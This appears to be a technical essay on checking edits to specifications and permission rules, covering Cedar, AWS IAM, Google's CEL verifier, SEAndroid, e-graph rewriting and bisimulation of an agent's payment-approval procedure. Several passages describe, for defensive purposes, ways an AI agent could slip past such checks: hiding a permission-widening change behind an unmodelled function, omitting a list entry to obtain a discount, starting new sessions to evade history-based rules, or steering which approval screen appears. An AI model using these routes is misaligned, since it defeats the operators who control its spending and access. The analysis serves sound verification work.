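| SymCert's components | 2,239 | 158 | 21,747 | 505 |
| The five analyses | 39 | under 1 | 512 | 7 |

Most of the work is therefore in building such a framework, and adding a new kind of comparison afterwards takes little effort. Changes to Cedar itself take more. When its designers added dates and durations, a developer who was new to Lean needed eight days to extend SymCert.

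A demonstration tool built on SymCert ran 1,527 queries on eight example applications. In every application, the median time was at most 18 milliseconds to generate a query and at most 37 milliseconds to solve one. In three applications, the tool found redundant rules and rules that other rules made ineffective, which may be authoring mistakes. The queries were fast, but each application had only 2 to 15 rules. The tool also compared rules within one version, so the experiment did not measure how many bad edits a comparison between versions would catch.

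Torlak's theorems assume that the solver is correct. The 566 lines of the model that deal with the solver have no proof either, and Philipp's certificate checkers couldn't fill this gap as they stand, since Cedar's queries can contain strings and sets. AWS's production service is a rewrite in Rust. AWS tests it every day against the Lean version on random inputs, but this testing can miss errors. Similar testing of Cedar's other components had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024, according to Cutler and colleagues. AWS's claim that analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production" goes further than the proofs do.

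### Comparing rules in other systems

Before Cedar, AWS built a solver-based tool, Zelkova, for the rules that control access to its cloud services, which are written in a simpler language called IAM. Torlak cites a billion Zelkova runs a day. She describes the translation of rules into solver input as sound but not complete, so Zelkova may report a difference that no real request can produce.

Zelkova analyses one set of rules at a time, which can give wrong results. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ace, a role in account 111, requests to read a file that belongs to account 222. The file's rules grant access to account 111 without mentioning Ace, and Ace's own rules permit reading the file. AWS allows the request because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace. Analysed separately, the file's rules don't let Ace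 in, so a tool that required both sets to allow the request would wrongly conclude that AWS denies it. For the same reason, an edit that adds "account 111" to the file's rules can give access to many roles it doesn't name.

Barnett's team, also at AWS, therefore modelled how the sets combine. They tested the model against AWS's actual engine on about 1,500 combinations of rules and requests, and the two agreed every time. The tests varied whether each set allowed or denied the request, but not how the set was written, because the team relied on Zelkova for that. One internal Amazon tool uses the model before changing the rules for a whole organisation. For selected permissions, it checks that the change permits no access that should stay forbidden and removes none that applications need. These are the two one-sided checks from the battery example.

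Google released a verifier in August 2026 for CEL, a language for short conditions in configuration files and permission rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents it as a safeguard for rules that AI agents write or edit. In the main example, the approved version allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)

An agent tries to simplify this and writes

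is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443

In CEL, && ("and") binds more tightly than || ("or"), so the production condition now applies only to port 80. The verifier reports "Violated" and gives a witness, port 443 outside production. Its equivalence check returns the same verdict whether an edit widens or narrows the rule, so the engineer has to work out from the witness that this edit widens it.

Google claims "zero false positives". If a possible difference depends on a custom function that the verifier has no model of, the verdict is "Inconclusive", and the automated release process continues. This avoids false alarms, but an agent could hide a change that widens permissions behind such a function. For nested data, the verifier searches only to a depth that the user sets. This limit is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that verification gives certainty for infinitely many inputs,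 unless a proof also covers the deeper cases. Google supports its claims with examples and a description of the method, but gives no measurements and no proof that the translation is correct.

The phone operating system Android poses a different problem because several rules may cause harm together. Its SEAndroid rules give every process and file a label and state which labels may read or write which others. If one process may read a secret file and write to a shared one, and a second may read the shared file and write to a public one, the secret can reach the public file even though no rule connects the two. Phone makers edit these rules for their own devices and may also relabel files, so the same label can stand for different files in two versions.

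*Differential Verification of Information Flow in SEAndroid Policies* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) handles both difficulties. For each version, its tool Mordente draws a graph of the labels, with an arrow wherever information can flow from one to another. It then matches a label in the old graph with one in the new graph if at least one file path has the first label in the old version and the second in the new one. The analyst can then write conditions that mention both versions, such as "every file that could influence an untrusted file before can still influence the same files now". In a small example, Mordente finds that this condition fails for the file B/b, which has lost its route to an untrusted file. The analyst doesn't need a full list of the system's security requirements, since the old version serves as the reference.

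The researchers tried Mordente on six rule sets from Google and Xiaomi phones, each containing about 41,000 to 64,000 permissions. They measured how long the comparisons took but did not search for dangerous edits on a large scale, which they left for future work.

| Tool | Evidence that the comparison is right | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| SymCert, for Cedar | proof in Lean, assuming a correct solver | median of at most 37 ms to solve a query |
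| Barnett and colleagues' model, for AWS IAM | about 1,500 tests against the real engine | median 182 ms, and 99% of a million requests within 349 ms |
| Google's verifier, for CEL | Google's own description | none |
| Mordente, for SEAndroid | proof on paper | 7 to 20 minutes to prepare each version, then 20 to 72 seconds per pair for seven conditions |

### What the rules leave out

Even a perfect comparison of Cedar rules covers only the calls that reach the gateway and the arguments they contain. AWS notes that a customer's tier comes from a signed-in identity, which the language model can't alter. But the model supplies the list of product types that the discount rule uses to exclude limited editions. An agent that leaves "limited_edition" off the list gets the discount, unless the discount tool checks the list against the order. Both versions of the rule have this weakness, so comparing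 them doesn't reveal it.

The rules also don't cover what a tool does after the gateway lets a call through. Suppose a refund tool reads its "amount" argument in cents, and its developers switch to dollars. A rule that permits amounts below 500 then allows refunds of almost $500 instead of almost $5, even though nobody has edited the rule. Something similar can happen with rules that use an outside score. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can depend on a content-safety score computed at the time of the call. A solver treats this score as an ordinary number, so replacing the program that computes it changes which calls get through without changing the formula.

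Calls that are each permitted can do harm in combination. Suppose an agent may already read customer records, and an edit lets it send email to outside addresses. Cedar's comparison would correctly label the email action "More Permissive", but it wouldn't report that customer records can now leave the company. An analysis like Mordente's could detect this if somebody described which tools bring information to the agent and which ones send it out. A single permitted call can also be harmful, such as a refund of an allowed size to the wrong customer.

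Cedar evaluates a standard rule on each request separately, so two orders of 150 units can get round a limit of 200. AWS has added a language called Dogwood, in which a rule can refer to the agent's earlier calls. For example, a rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. These rules apply only to the history of the current session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If a rule forbids sending email after reading a confidential file, an agent that can start a new session can read the file in one session and send the email in the next.

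## Proving two versions equal by rewriting

Engineers often edit a specification only to make it easier to read, as when AWS's photo-sharing rule was split into three. An SMT solver checks such an edit by looking for a case where the versions differ. Rewriting instead tries to prove that they agree by turning one version into the other, using laws that never change a formula's meaning, such as the law that "not (x and y)" equals "(not x) or (not y)". If it succeeds, the chain of small steps shows the reviewer why the versions are equivalent.

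Ordinary rewriting replaces the old formula at every step, so applying laws in the wrong order can remove a part that a later law needed. *Equality saturation* avoids this by keeping every form it finds. It stores them in an *e-graph*, which groups equal expressions together.

The parts of an expression in an e-graph are groups, so a few groups can represent many expressions. Suciu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Semantic foundations of equality saturation*, give an example in which seven uses of an operation f combine eight copies of a constant. One law lets g replace f wherever f's two arguments are equal. The finished e-graph has only four groups but represents 128 forms of the whole expression.

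### The steps on a discount rule

Suppose the online shop has accepted the looser discount rule from AWS's example, so that it is now the approved version. Write q for "the order has at least 50 units", L for "it includes a limited edition" and H for "it has more than 200 units". An engineer wants to split the rule in two, one part for orders without limited editions and one for orders of up to 200 units:

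Approved: q ∧ ¬(L ∧ H)

Proposed: (q ∧ ¬L) ∨ (q ∧ ¬H)

Two laws are enough to connect them:

De Morgan's law: ¬(x ∧ y) → ¬x ∨ ¬y

Distribution: x ∧ (y ∨ z) → (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z)

Here the arrow means "may become", and x, y and z can stand for any formula. The method has six steps.

1. *Insert both versions.* Each distinct part gets its own group, and the versions share the parts they have in common:

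| Group | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | q, L, H | the three basic statements |
| 4 | group 2 ∧ group 3 | L ∧ H |
| 5 | ¬ group 4 | ¬(L ∧ H) |
| 6 | group 1 ∧ group 5 | **approved version** |
| 7, 8 | ¬ group 2, ¬ group 3 | ¬L, ¬H |
| 9, 10 | group 1 ∧ group 7, group 1 ∧ group 8 | q ∧ ¬L, q ∧ ¬H |
| 11 | group 9 ∨ group 10 | **proposed version** |

2. *Match the rules.* The program looks for the left side of each law. De Morgan's law matches group 5, with L as x and H as y.
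3. *Add the rewritten form.* This is ¬L ∨ ¬H. Its parts already exist, so the program only adds "group 7 ∨ group 8".
4. *Merge.* The new form joins group 5, which now contains both ¬(L ∧ H) and ¬L ∨ ¬H.
5. *Restore congruence.* If two expressions apply the same operation to the same groups, their own groups must merge too. Nothing needs merging here. But if the proposed version had been q ∧ (¬L ∨ ¬H), it would now consist of the same two groups as the approved version, and this step would have merged them.
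6. *Test.* The versions are still in groups 6 and 11, so the program returns to step 2.

In the second round, distribution matches group 6, because the first round added a form with an "or" to group 5. The approved version as written has no "or", so distribution could not match without that form. The rewritten form is (q ∧ ¬L) ∨ (q ∧ ¬H), which the e-graph already holds as group 11. Groups 6 and 11 therefore merge, so the two versions are equivalent.

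A third round would change nothing, so the e-graph is *saturated*. *egg* (2020), which describes a widely used library for this method, notes that rewriting only adds information to an e-graph, so the original expression is still there at the end. The test in step 6 is standard. *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (2021) also proves two expressions equal by inserting both and checking whether their groups ever merge.

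### What a failure to merge means

If we remove the distribution law and start again, De Morgan's law still adds ¬L ∨ ¬H to group 5, but then no rule produces anything new. The e-graph is saturated, with the approved version in group 6 and the proposed one in group 11. The versions are still equivalent, but the remaining rule isn't enough to prove it.

A real difference would produce the same result. Suppose the engineer forgets the second q and writes (q ∧ ¬L) ∨ ¬H, which gives the discount to an order of ten units. The two versions stay in separate groups, and the e-graph provides no witness. The right verdict in both cases is "inconclusive", even though the program stopped by itself.

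Missing background facts have the same effect. Any order with more than 200 units also has at least 50, so an engineer can safely shorten q ∧ H to H. But an e-graph treats q and H as unrelated symbols unless someone adds a rule that connects them.

Besides proving equality, the method can check for widenings. A proposed version Q allows nothing that the approved version P forbids exactly when Q ∧ P is equivalent to Q, so a program can insert both formulas and test whether they merge.

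### How one wrong rule spreads

Suppose the rules include x/x = 1, without the condition that x isn't zero, and 0/x = 0. Both match the expression 0/0. The first rule puts it in the same group as 1 and the second puts it in the same group as 0, so the e-graph treats 0 and 1 as equal.

An error that puts 1 and 0 in the same group can spread to every other number. If other rules turn x into x·1 and x·0 into 0, then every number x equals x·1, which by congruence equals x·0, which equals 0. All numbers are then in one group, so the conditions "t > 45" and "t > 60" also merge, and the tool reports that raising a battery's temperature limit from 45 to 60 degrees changes nothing.

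Neither version needs to contain 0/0 for this to happen, because other rules can create such an expression. Briggs and Panchekha (2022), in *Synthesizing Mathematical Identities with E-Graphs*, point out that a/b → 1/(b/a) turns the harmless 0/1 into 1/(1/0). They started with the rules of Herbie, a tool that makes numerical calculations more accurate, and found that two of these rules together prove 0 = 1. Herbie can tolerate this because it runs the rules for only a few rounds and goes back to an earlier state if two obviously different expressions merge. A safety check shouldn't rely on these safeguards, since the expressions in a wrong merge may not be obviously different.

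Briggs and Panchekha needed many rounds, so they kept only rules whose right side is defined wherever the left side is. For example, a/(b·c) → (a/b)/c passes, because b·c is nonzero only if b and c both are. Other systems keep the risky rule and add a condition. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (Pal, Saiki and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that turns a/a into "1 if a isn't zero, otherwise a/a". A program can also record facts about each group, such as a lower bound that rises as the program learns more (*Better Together*, 2023). The rule x/x = 1 is safe for any group whose lower bound is above zero.

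Which laws of logic hold depends on the specification language. Some languages evaluate "and" from left to right and stop at the first false part. There, "false and error" gives false while "error and false" gives an error, so a rule that swaps the two sides is unsound.

### Proving the rules and checking the result

De Morgan's law has two variables, so a truth table with four rows proves it, and distribution, with three variables, needs eight rows. An SMT solver can prove a law about numbers by showing that no values make the two sides differ. Each law needs only one proof, since its variables can stand for any expression.

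Pal's team built Enumo, a language for writing programs that find rewrite rules. One of their programs lists many small expressions, evaluates them on sample inputs, and proposes a rule wherever two expressions give the same value on every sample. Two such expressions may still differ on other inputs, so the program then uses the solver z3 to check each proposed rule. The team warns that a single incorrect rule can make the whole system unsound.

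The e-graph software may also contain bugs, so a careful reviewer will want a proof of each result. For the discount rule, the proof has two steps:

| Form | Law that justifies the step |
|---|---|
| q ∧ ¬(L ∧ H) | (approved version) |
| q ∧ (¬L ∨ ¬H) | De Morgan's law, applied inside the "and" |
| (q ∧ ¬L) ∨ (q ∧ ¬H) | distribution |

A simple program can check such a proof without an e-graph. Producing the proof requires a record of why each pair of expressions in the e-graph was merged. The record gives either the law used or, for a merge by congruence, which parts had become equal. The program that builds the proof follows these records from one version to the other, and wherever it meets a merge by congruence, it adds a smaller proof that the parts are equal.

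In *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure*, Flatt, Coward and colleagues (2022) made egg the first equality saturation tool that produces proofs. They also made the proofs shorter. An e-graph that already records a = b and b = c usually discards a = c if it is added later, so its proof of a = c takes two steps instead of one. Their method keeps these extra equalities and uses them as shortcuts. On 3,760 test problems, the resulting proofs were on average 72.8% as long as those from z3, excluding the 5% of cases where z3 timed out.

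In a case study on six Intel circuit designs, equality saturation optimised the circuits in less than a minute, but Intel's existing verification tool needed 4.7 hours to replay the proofs. Shorter proofs cut this to 2.3 hours.

A proof of this kind protects against bugs in the e-graph software but not against a wrong law. If the checker's own list of laws contains x/x = 1, the checker will accept the proof that 0 equals 1. An AI system that proposes an edit may therefore supply the proof, but it shouldn't be able to add laws to the list.

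### When saturation decides equality

Suciu and colleagues show when separate groups prove that two versions are not equal *under the rules*. Every rule must run in both directions and have the same variables on both sides. If equality saturation then stops by itself, each group contains exactly the expressions that the rules make equal. Suppose De Morgan's law is the only rule in the discount example, and the program also runs it from right to left. The conditions are met, and saturation still leaves the versions in separate groups. This proves that De Morgan's law alone can't connect them, but it doesn't show whether the shop's discounts have changed.

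The result requires rules that work in both directions, because two versions may be connected only through a third formula. Suppose one rule turns C into A and another turns C into B. If the program inserts A and B, neither rule matches, so it never produces C and cannot prove A and B equal.

The condition on variables is severe. The law x ∧ (x ∨ y) = x fails it because y appears only on the left, so a program applying the law from right to left would have to choose a term for y. Rules that meet the condition can only prove equalities that also meet it, so no complete set of laws for "and", "or" and "not" meets it.

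Saturation may also never happen. For example, applying the rule even(x) → even(x + 2) to even(0) adds even(0 + 2), then even((0 + 2) + 2), and so on. All these statements belong to one group, but the numbers inside them are different, so each number needs its own group. The rule x → x ∧ x also produces infinitely many expressions, but it doesn't cause this problem because the e-graph can represent them all with a group that refers to itself.

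No program can decide in general whether saturation will stop. Suciu and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the halting problem, the method used earlier to show that no program can compare all specifications. Given any program M, they construct rules that simulate its steps and put all its states in one group. If M runs forever, that group has infinitely many members, but a finite e-graph could still represent them if they formed a repeating pattern. To rule this out, the construction also makes the simulated program list the prime numbers. No finite e-graph can represent exactly the primes, so saturation stops exactly when M halts.

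For given rules and a given starting expression, a program can at least confirm that saturation stops by running saturation until it does. Whether it stops for *every* starting expression is even harder to decide, because no search can reliably confirm either answer.

Passing one test guarantees that saturation stops. The test uses a diagram with a point for each place an expression can occur, such as "inside a not" or "left of an and".

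- If a rule moves a variable from one place to another, draw an arrow between the two places.
- If a rule builds a new part around a variable, draw a *special* arrow from the variable's place inside that part to the place of the part itself.

If no loop contains a special arrow, the rules are *weakly term acyclic*. Saturation then stops for every starting e-graph, and the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the e-graph's size. A loop with a special arrow means that a newly built part could move to a place where it causes the rules to build another.

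De Morgan's law passes when applied only from left to right. Its arrows lead from "and" to "not", and its special arrows lead from "not" to "or", where they end. Distribution fails because it moves y from inside an "or" to inside an "and", and puts that "and" inside a new "or". The discount example stopped anyway, so failing the test doesn't mean saturation will run forever. De Morgan's law also fails when applied in both directions, as the result about equality requires, so it can be hard to get both guarantees at once.

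Pal and colleagues write that saturation is rare in practice, and *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) also reports that applications often stop at a time limit. A run that merges the two versions before the limit still proves them equivalent, but one that reaches the limit without merging them is inconclusive.

### Comparing compiled programs and language models

In *HEC*, Yin, Song and colleagues (2025) use equality saturation to check whether a compiler kept a program's meaning the same when rewriting it to run faster. Their tool, also called HEC, puts both versions of the program into one e-graph. It has 62 fixed rules for logic and arithmetic, including De Morgan's law. Fixed rules don't work well for loops, because the compiler may combine two, eight or any other number of repetitions. For loops, HEC creates new rules for the programs being compared and uses z3 to check that the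 rules' conditions hold.

The largest test of the logic and arithmetic rules had 108,012 lines of code and took 2,305 seconds. Most tests with loops took less than a minute, though the time grew exponentially when the compiler had expanded a loop twice. HEC also exposed two faults in mlir-opt, the optimisation tool of a widely used compiler framework:

- *A loop that should never start.* The original loop counts from n + 10 up to 2n. If n is 5, it would have to count from 15 up to 10, so it does nothing. The optimised version runs its body once.
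- *A merged pair of loops.* The first loop copies each entry of a list into the next place, and the second adds 1 to every entry except the first. Starting from a, this gives a, a + 1, a + 1 and so on. The compiler combined the loops, and the result became a, a + 1, a + 2 and so on.

HEC reports "not equivalent" whenever it has no more rules to apply, although Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it can give this result for equivalent programs. Even so, the two faults are certain because the programs give different results on concrete inputs, such as n = 5.

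Other researchers have applied the method to AI models. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) checks models whose calculations run on several machines. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares two implementations of the same language model, one from the Transformers library and one from vLLM, which companies use to run models quickly. Their tool, Emerge, finds its own rules. It runs both implementations on the same input, looks for places where they compute nearly the same values, and proposes a rule that would explain the match.

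Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems, which the developers confirmed. In one, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting under certain configurations. For correct pairs from five model families, Emerge established equivalence in 11 to 350 seconds.

These verdicts are weaker than HEC's. Emerge used 86 rules for the five families, counting a rule again for each family that needed it. An SMT solver proved 64 of them, but the other 22 involved operations too complicated for the solver, so they were checked only by random tests, which they passed. Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong result from a rule that was tested but not proved, but they note that such a rule could lead to a false "equivalent". Emerge also learns only from the parts of a program that its inputs reach, and two of the three bugs it missed were in parts they didn't reach.

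All of these tools compare programs, but e-graphs also help compare specifications, because SMT solvers use them internally. *Sundance* (2026), which describes the solver that ignored the commands for separating queries, calls the e-graph that solver's central data structure. Size shouldn't prevent e-graphs from being used directly on specifications, since a set of permission rules is tiny compared with 100,000 lines of code. Writing and proving a set of laws that fits the specification language, including its errors and background facts, would be harder.

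### Merging two edits

Dalrymple suggested another use for e-graphs in June 2024, in the mailing-list discussion that Dougherty had started. When two people edit the same specification, a program could use equal forms to merge their edits. Suppose the approved version contains the rule R, "if the battery is hot, the charger is off", in two different files. One engineer deletes the first copy as redundant, and another deletes the second. Each edit is harmless on its own, but a merge that carries out both deletions removes the rule, and the charger may then run when the battery is hot.

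Dalrymple's method treats each edit as a series of rewrites, in this case R ∧ R → R. To merge, the program tries to apply each engineer's rewrites to the other's version. The first engineer's version is R, which doesn't match R ∧ R as written, but R ∧ R is in the same group, so the program uses that form, applies the second engineer's rewrite and gets R. It then applies the first engineer's rewrite to the second engineer's version in the same way and gets R again. The two results are in the same group, so the merge succeeds and the merged version keeps the rule.

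Dalrymple doubted that ARIA's programme would need such merging. For safety, that doubt seems justified as long as somebody compares every merged version with the approved one. For example, the careless merge above is a widening, so a solver would immediately find the witness "hot and charging". Dalrymple still thought combining e-graphs with structured databases might be worthwhile, because it could help produce fast executable versions of world models.

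### What rewriting and solvers return

| | Rewriting | SMT solving |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, and the tool succeeds | a chain of steps, each justified by a named law | "unsat" for both queries, sometimes with a certificate |
| Different, and the tool succeeds | (cannot happen without further guarantees) | a witness |
| The tool gives up | two separate groups | "unknown" or a timeout |
| Typical cause of a false "equivalent" | a wrong law | a bug in the solver or the translation |

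For most edits to permission rules, a solver is the better first choice because it can find a witness if the edit widens the rules. Rewriting is useful where the solver has no suitable method, because somebody only has to supply the laws, such as "always (a and b)" equals "always a, and always b". Rewriting also suits large edits that leave most of the text alone, since the two versions share all unchanged parts from the start.

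A failed proof attempt can still help a reviewer find the change. When Emerge fails to merge two implementations, it traces the mismatch back from the outputs to the earliest pair of operations it couldn't match. For 6 of the 10 known bugs it detected, that pair was exactly where the mistake was.

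## Comparing models that act step by step

The discount rule is a formula about a single order. Other specifications, such as a messaging protocol or the procedure an AI agent must follow before it spends money, describe how a system moves from one state to the next. The usual mathematical model is a *transition system*, a set of states with labelled steps between them.

Suppose an AI agent must send a request to a human operator before each payment. In the approved version, the request leads to a state where the operator can approve or refuse. An engineer then reorganises the screens, and in the proposed version the request leads to one of two states, one with only an "approve" button and the other with only a "refuse" button.

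| Version | State | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | p0 | request, to p1 |
| | p1 | approve, to p2; refuse, to p2 |
| | p2 | none |
| Proposed | q0 | request, to q1; request, to q2 |
| | q1 | approve, to q3 |
| | q2 | refuse, to q3 |
| | q3 | none |

Both versions have the same four traces: the empty one, "request", "request, approve" and "request, refuse". So they are *trace equivalent*, but the operator no longer has a choice. Whoever or whatever selects the screen now makes the decision, and the transition system doesn't specify who or what that is. If the AI agent can influence the selection, it can get its own payments approved.

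Linear temporal logic can't express the difference. As Larsen, Schilling and Srba note in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods*, two states are trace equivalent exactly if they satisfy the same formulas of that logic. To detect the change, a reviewer needs a relation that also compares the options available at each step.

### Matching states instead of traces

A *simulation* is a set of pairs of states, one from each version. For every pair, whenever the first state has a step, the second must have a step with the same label, and the pair of states these steps lead to must also be in the set. The second state in each pair then *simulates* the first.

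Here the approved version simulates the proposed one. The pairs are (q0, p0), (q1, p1), (q2, p1) and (q3, p2), and p1 can copy whatever q1 or q2 does. The proposed version does not simulate the approved one, because when p0 moves to p1, q0 has to move to q1 or q2, and neither allows both "approve" and "refuse". A one-sided check for widenings would pass this edit, because the proposed version allows nothing new.

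A *bisimulation* is a set of pairs of states in which each state in a pair can match every step of the other, and the resulting states are also a pair in the set. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation pairs them. The starting states p0 and q0 are not bisimilar, because a bisimulation that paired them would also have to pair p1 with some state, and no suitable state exists.

Simulations in both directions don't guarantee a bisimulation. Suppose a milder edit keeps the state with both buttons, but sometimes shows a screen with only "approve" instead. Each version simulates the other, because the state with both buttons can copy anything the "approve"-only screen does. They still aren't bisimilar, as we can see from a game that Larsen and colleagues describe. Two players each have a token on the starting state of one version. In each round, the first player moves a token along some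 step, and the second has to answer by moving the other token along a step with the same label. In the game for bisimulation, the first player may swap the tokens before any round. The first player moves to the "approve"-only screen, and the second has to answer by moving to p1. The first then swaps tokens and plays "refuse", which the second can't match from the "approve"-only screen. A reviewer therefore can't establish bisimilarity by checking simulation separately in each direction.

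Simulation between programs goes back at least to a 1971 paper by Robin Milner, according to *where simulation came from* (2025). Bisimulation followed around 1980, in work by Milner and David Park. Sangiorgi (2011), in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, reports that researchers in modal logic and set theory discovered it around the same time.

### Partition refinement on seven states

To find out which states are bisimilar, most programs use *partition refinement*. The program starts with all states in one block and splits blocks until no further split is possible:

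1. Look for a block in which one state has a step with some label into some block, and another state has no step with that label into that block.
2. Split the block to separate such states.
3. Repeat until every block is stable. States that remain together are bisimilar.

For the payment procedure, this takes two rounds:

| Round | Blocks | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {p0, p1, p2, q0, q1, q2, q3} | |
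| 1 | {p0, q0}, {p1}, {q1}, {q2}, {p2, q3} | the states allow different labels |
| 2 | {p0}, {q0}, {p1}, {q1}, {q2}, {p2, q3} | "request" leads from p0 to the block of p1, but not from q0 |
| 3 | no change | |

Only the two final states, p2 and q3, are bisimilar. The starting states are in different blocks, so the versions differ.

Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, give the running times of partition-refinement algorithms for a system with n states and m steps. An early algorithm by Kanellakis and Smolka takes time proportional to mn. Paige and Tarjan reduced this to m log n by leaving the largest part of a split block in place and moving only the smaller parts. Each move puts a state in a block at most half the size of its old one, so in a system with a million states, no state moves more than 19 times. Groote and colleagues prove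 that no algorithm based on partition refinement can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

Bisimilarity, the strictest of the three relations, is also the fastest to check. Checking simulation takes time proportional to mn, and checking trace equivalence is PSPACE-complete. As with timed automata, bisimilar models have the same traces, so a reviewer who only cares about traces can first check for bisimilarity using partition refinement.

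### A formula that explains the difference

A verdict of "not bisimilar" doesn't tell the reviewer what has changed, and in this example no trace can serve as a witness. Matthew Hennessy and Milner devised a logic that can describe the difference. Besides "and" and "or", it has two constructions for each label a:

- ⟨a⟩φ means that *some* step labelled a leads to a state where φ holds.
- [a]φ means that *every* step labelled a leads to a state where φ holds.

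A program can build a separating formula by going back through the rounds of partition refinement. Round 2 separated p0 from q0 because only p0 has a "request" step to the block of p1. The formula therefore begins with ⟨request⟩ and continues with a description that fits p1 but neither q1 nor q2. Round 1 provides the description, since p1 differs from q1 by allowing "refuse" and from q2 by allowing "approve". The result is

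⟨request⟩(⟨approve⟩true ∧ ⟨refuse⟩true)

or "there is a request after which the operator can both approve and refuse". This is true of the approved version and false of the proposed one.

The formula [request]⟨refuse⟩true also distinguishes the two models. It means "after every request, the operator can refuse", which looks much more like a safety requirement. If a comparison produces a formula like this, the team could add it to the specification and test every later version against it.

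The *Hennessy–Milner theorem* guarantees that such a formula exists whenever two states are not bisimilar, provided each state has only finitely many next states for each label. Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026) proved the theorem in Lean in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*. The proof finds one formula for each possible next state and joins them with "and", which works only if there are finitely many.

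Separating formulas can get very long, which makes them hard to read. *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* (Martens and Groote, 2023) shows that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a program can quickly find one that reaches as few steps ahead as possible. For the payment procedure, the minimum is two steps, because p0 and q0 were still in the same block after round 1. In Martens and Groote's tests, these formulas were much smaller than those from an older method in common use.

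A reviewer may also want to know how strict a relation has to be to detect the edit. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann, 2021) presents a web tool that searches for different kinds of formulas that are true of one version and false of the other, then reports which of a family of relations still hold. For the payment procedure, trace equivalence holds, while simulation and CSP's failures comparison both detect the change. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace* (2024) extends the method to systems with internal steps, but the extended version takes exponential time.

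### One-sided checks that protect a choice

For a safety review, bisimilarity is often too strict, since it also rejects edits that forbid something dangerous. Plain simulation is too permissive, since it accepts the proposed payment procedure and even a version that does nothing.

*Ready simulation* is a compromise that also requires paired states to allow the same labels. The proposed payment procedure fails this check because p1 allows "refuse" but its partner q1 does not. According to van Glabbeek and Ploeger, researchers widely regard ready simulation as an appropriate one-sided relation when it matters that a system can get stuck, and finding one is as hard as finding a plain simulation. But because the condition applies to every label, the check can also reject an edit that only restricts the AI agent. For example, if an edit stops the agent from requesting payments, p0 allows "request"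 but its partner no longer does.

Larsen and colleagues recommend a more selective relation, *modal refinement*. Whoever writes the approved version marks each step as one that a proposed version *may* or *must* keep. A proposed version passes if every step it allows matches a step in the approved version and it matches every "must" step there. In the payment procedure, "request" would be a "may" step, while "approve" and "refuse" would be "must" steps. An edit that removes requests would then pass, but one that removes the operator's "refuse" button would fail.

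Checking modal refinement takes polynomial time. If the check passes, every system that satisfies the proposed version also satisfies the approved one. But the check can fail even when this is true, and finding an exact answer takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Hiding internal steps

Models often contain steps that no outsider can see, such as writing to a log. The usual label for such a step is τ. Suppose an edit adds a logging step between the request and when the operator can decide. The two versions differ under bisimilarity as defined so far, often called *strong* bisimilarity, because only one has a τ-step there.

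*Branching bisimulation* ignores internal steps that make no difference to what can happen later. Jansen, Groote and colleagues (2019), in *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity*, define it as follows. When one state of a pair takes a step, its partner can respond in two ways:

- If the step is internal and the state it leads to still matches the partner, the partner can stay where it is.
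- The partner can first take internal steps to a state that still matches, and then take a step with the same label to a state that matches the new one.

The log entry passes this test because the states before and after it both match p1. Suppose instead that the internal step is a timeout that removes the "refuse" button. The traces are still the same as in the approved version. But the state after the timeout doesn't match p1, where the operator can refuse, and p1 has no internal step that could match the timeout. The versions are therefore not branching bisimilar.

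Endless internal activity needs separate treatment. The algorithm by Jansen and colleagues first merges all states on a loop of internal steps, since these states are branching bisimilar. The comparison would therefore show no difference if a new version could retry its log entry forever, even though the operator might never get to decide. *An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation* (2016) describes an easy way to fix this by marking every state on such a loop so that it no longer matches unmarked states.

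### Five versions of the Algorand protocol

Garavel (2026), in *Guidelines for Producing Concise LNT Models*, used bisimilarity to check a series of edits to a model of the Algorand blockchain's consensus protocol. This protocol lets the network's computers, called nodes, agree on whether to accept a proposed block of data even if some nodes are malicious. Garavel wanted to make the model shorter and more readable without changing its meaning.

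| Version | Main edit | Lines | States with 4 honest nodes | States with 2 honest and 2 malicious nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | starting point | 769 | 24,230 | 42,509 |
| U1 | duplicated code moved to shared files | 607 | 24,230 | 42,509 |
| U2 | similar processes combined into one with a parameter | 320 | 24,599 | 42,509 |
| U3 | repeated sequences merged | 288 | 20,665 | 34,679 |
| U4 | recursive calls replaced by loops | 250 | 20,905 | 35,059 |
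| All five, after merging bisimilar states | | | 12,059 | 19,486 |

A comparison tool confirmed that the five versions are strongly bisimilar on both networks. Unmerged state counts don't indicate whether versions are equivalent. On the first network, U2 has slightly more states than U1, although it behaves the same way and has about half as many lines.

One of the laws behind U3 lets an engineer move a common *ending* out of a choice, so "first B1 then B, or first B2 then B" becomes "B1 or B2, and then B". Garavel warns that the law doesn't hold for a common *beginning*. The payment procedure shows why. Its proposed version is "request then approve, or request then refuse", and its approved version is "request, and then approve or refuse". An engineer tidying up a model could easily turn one into the other.

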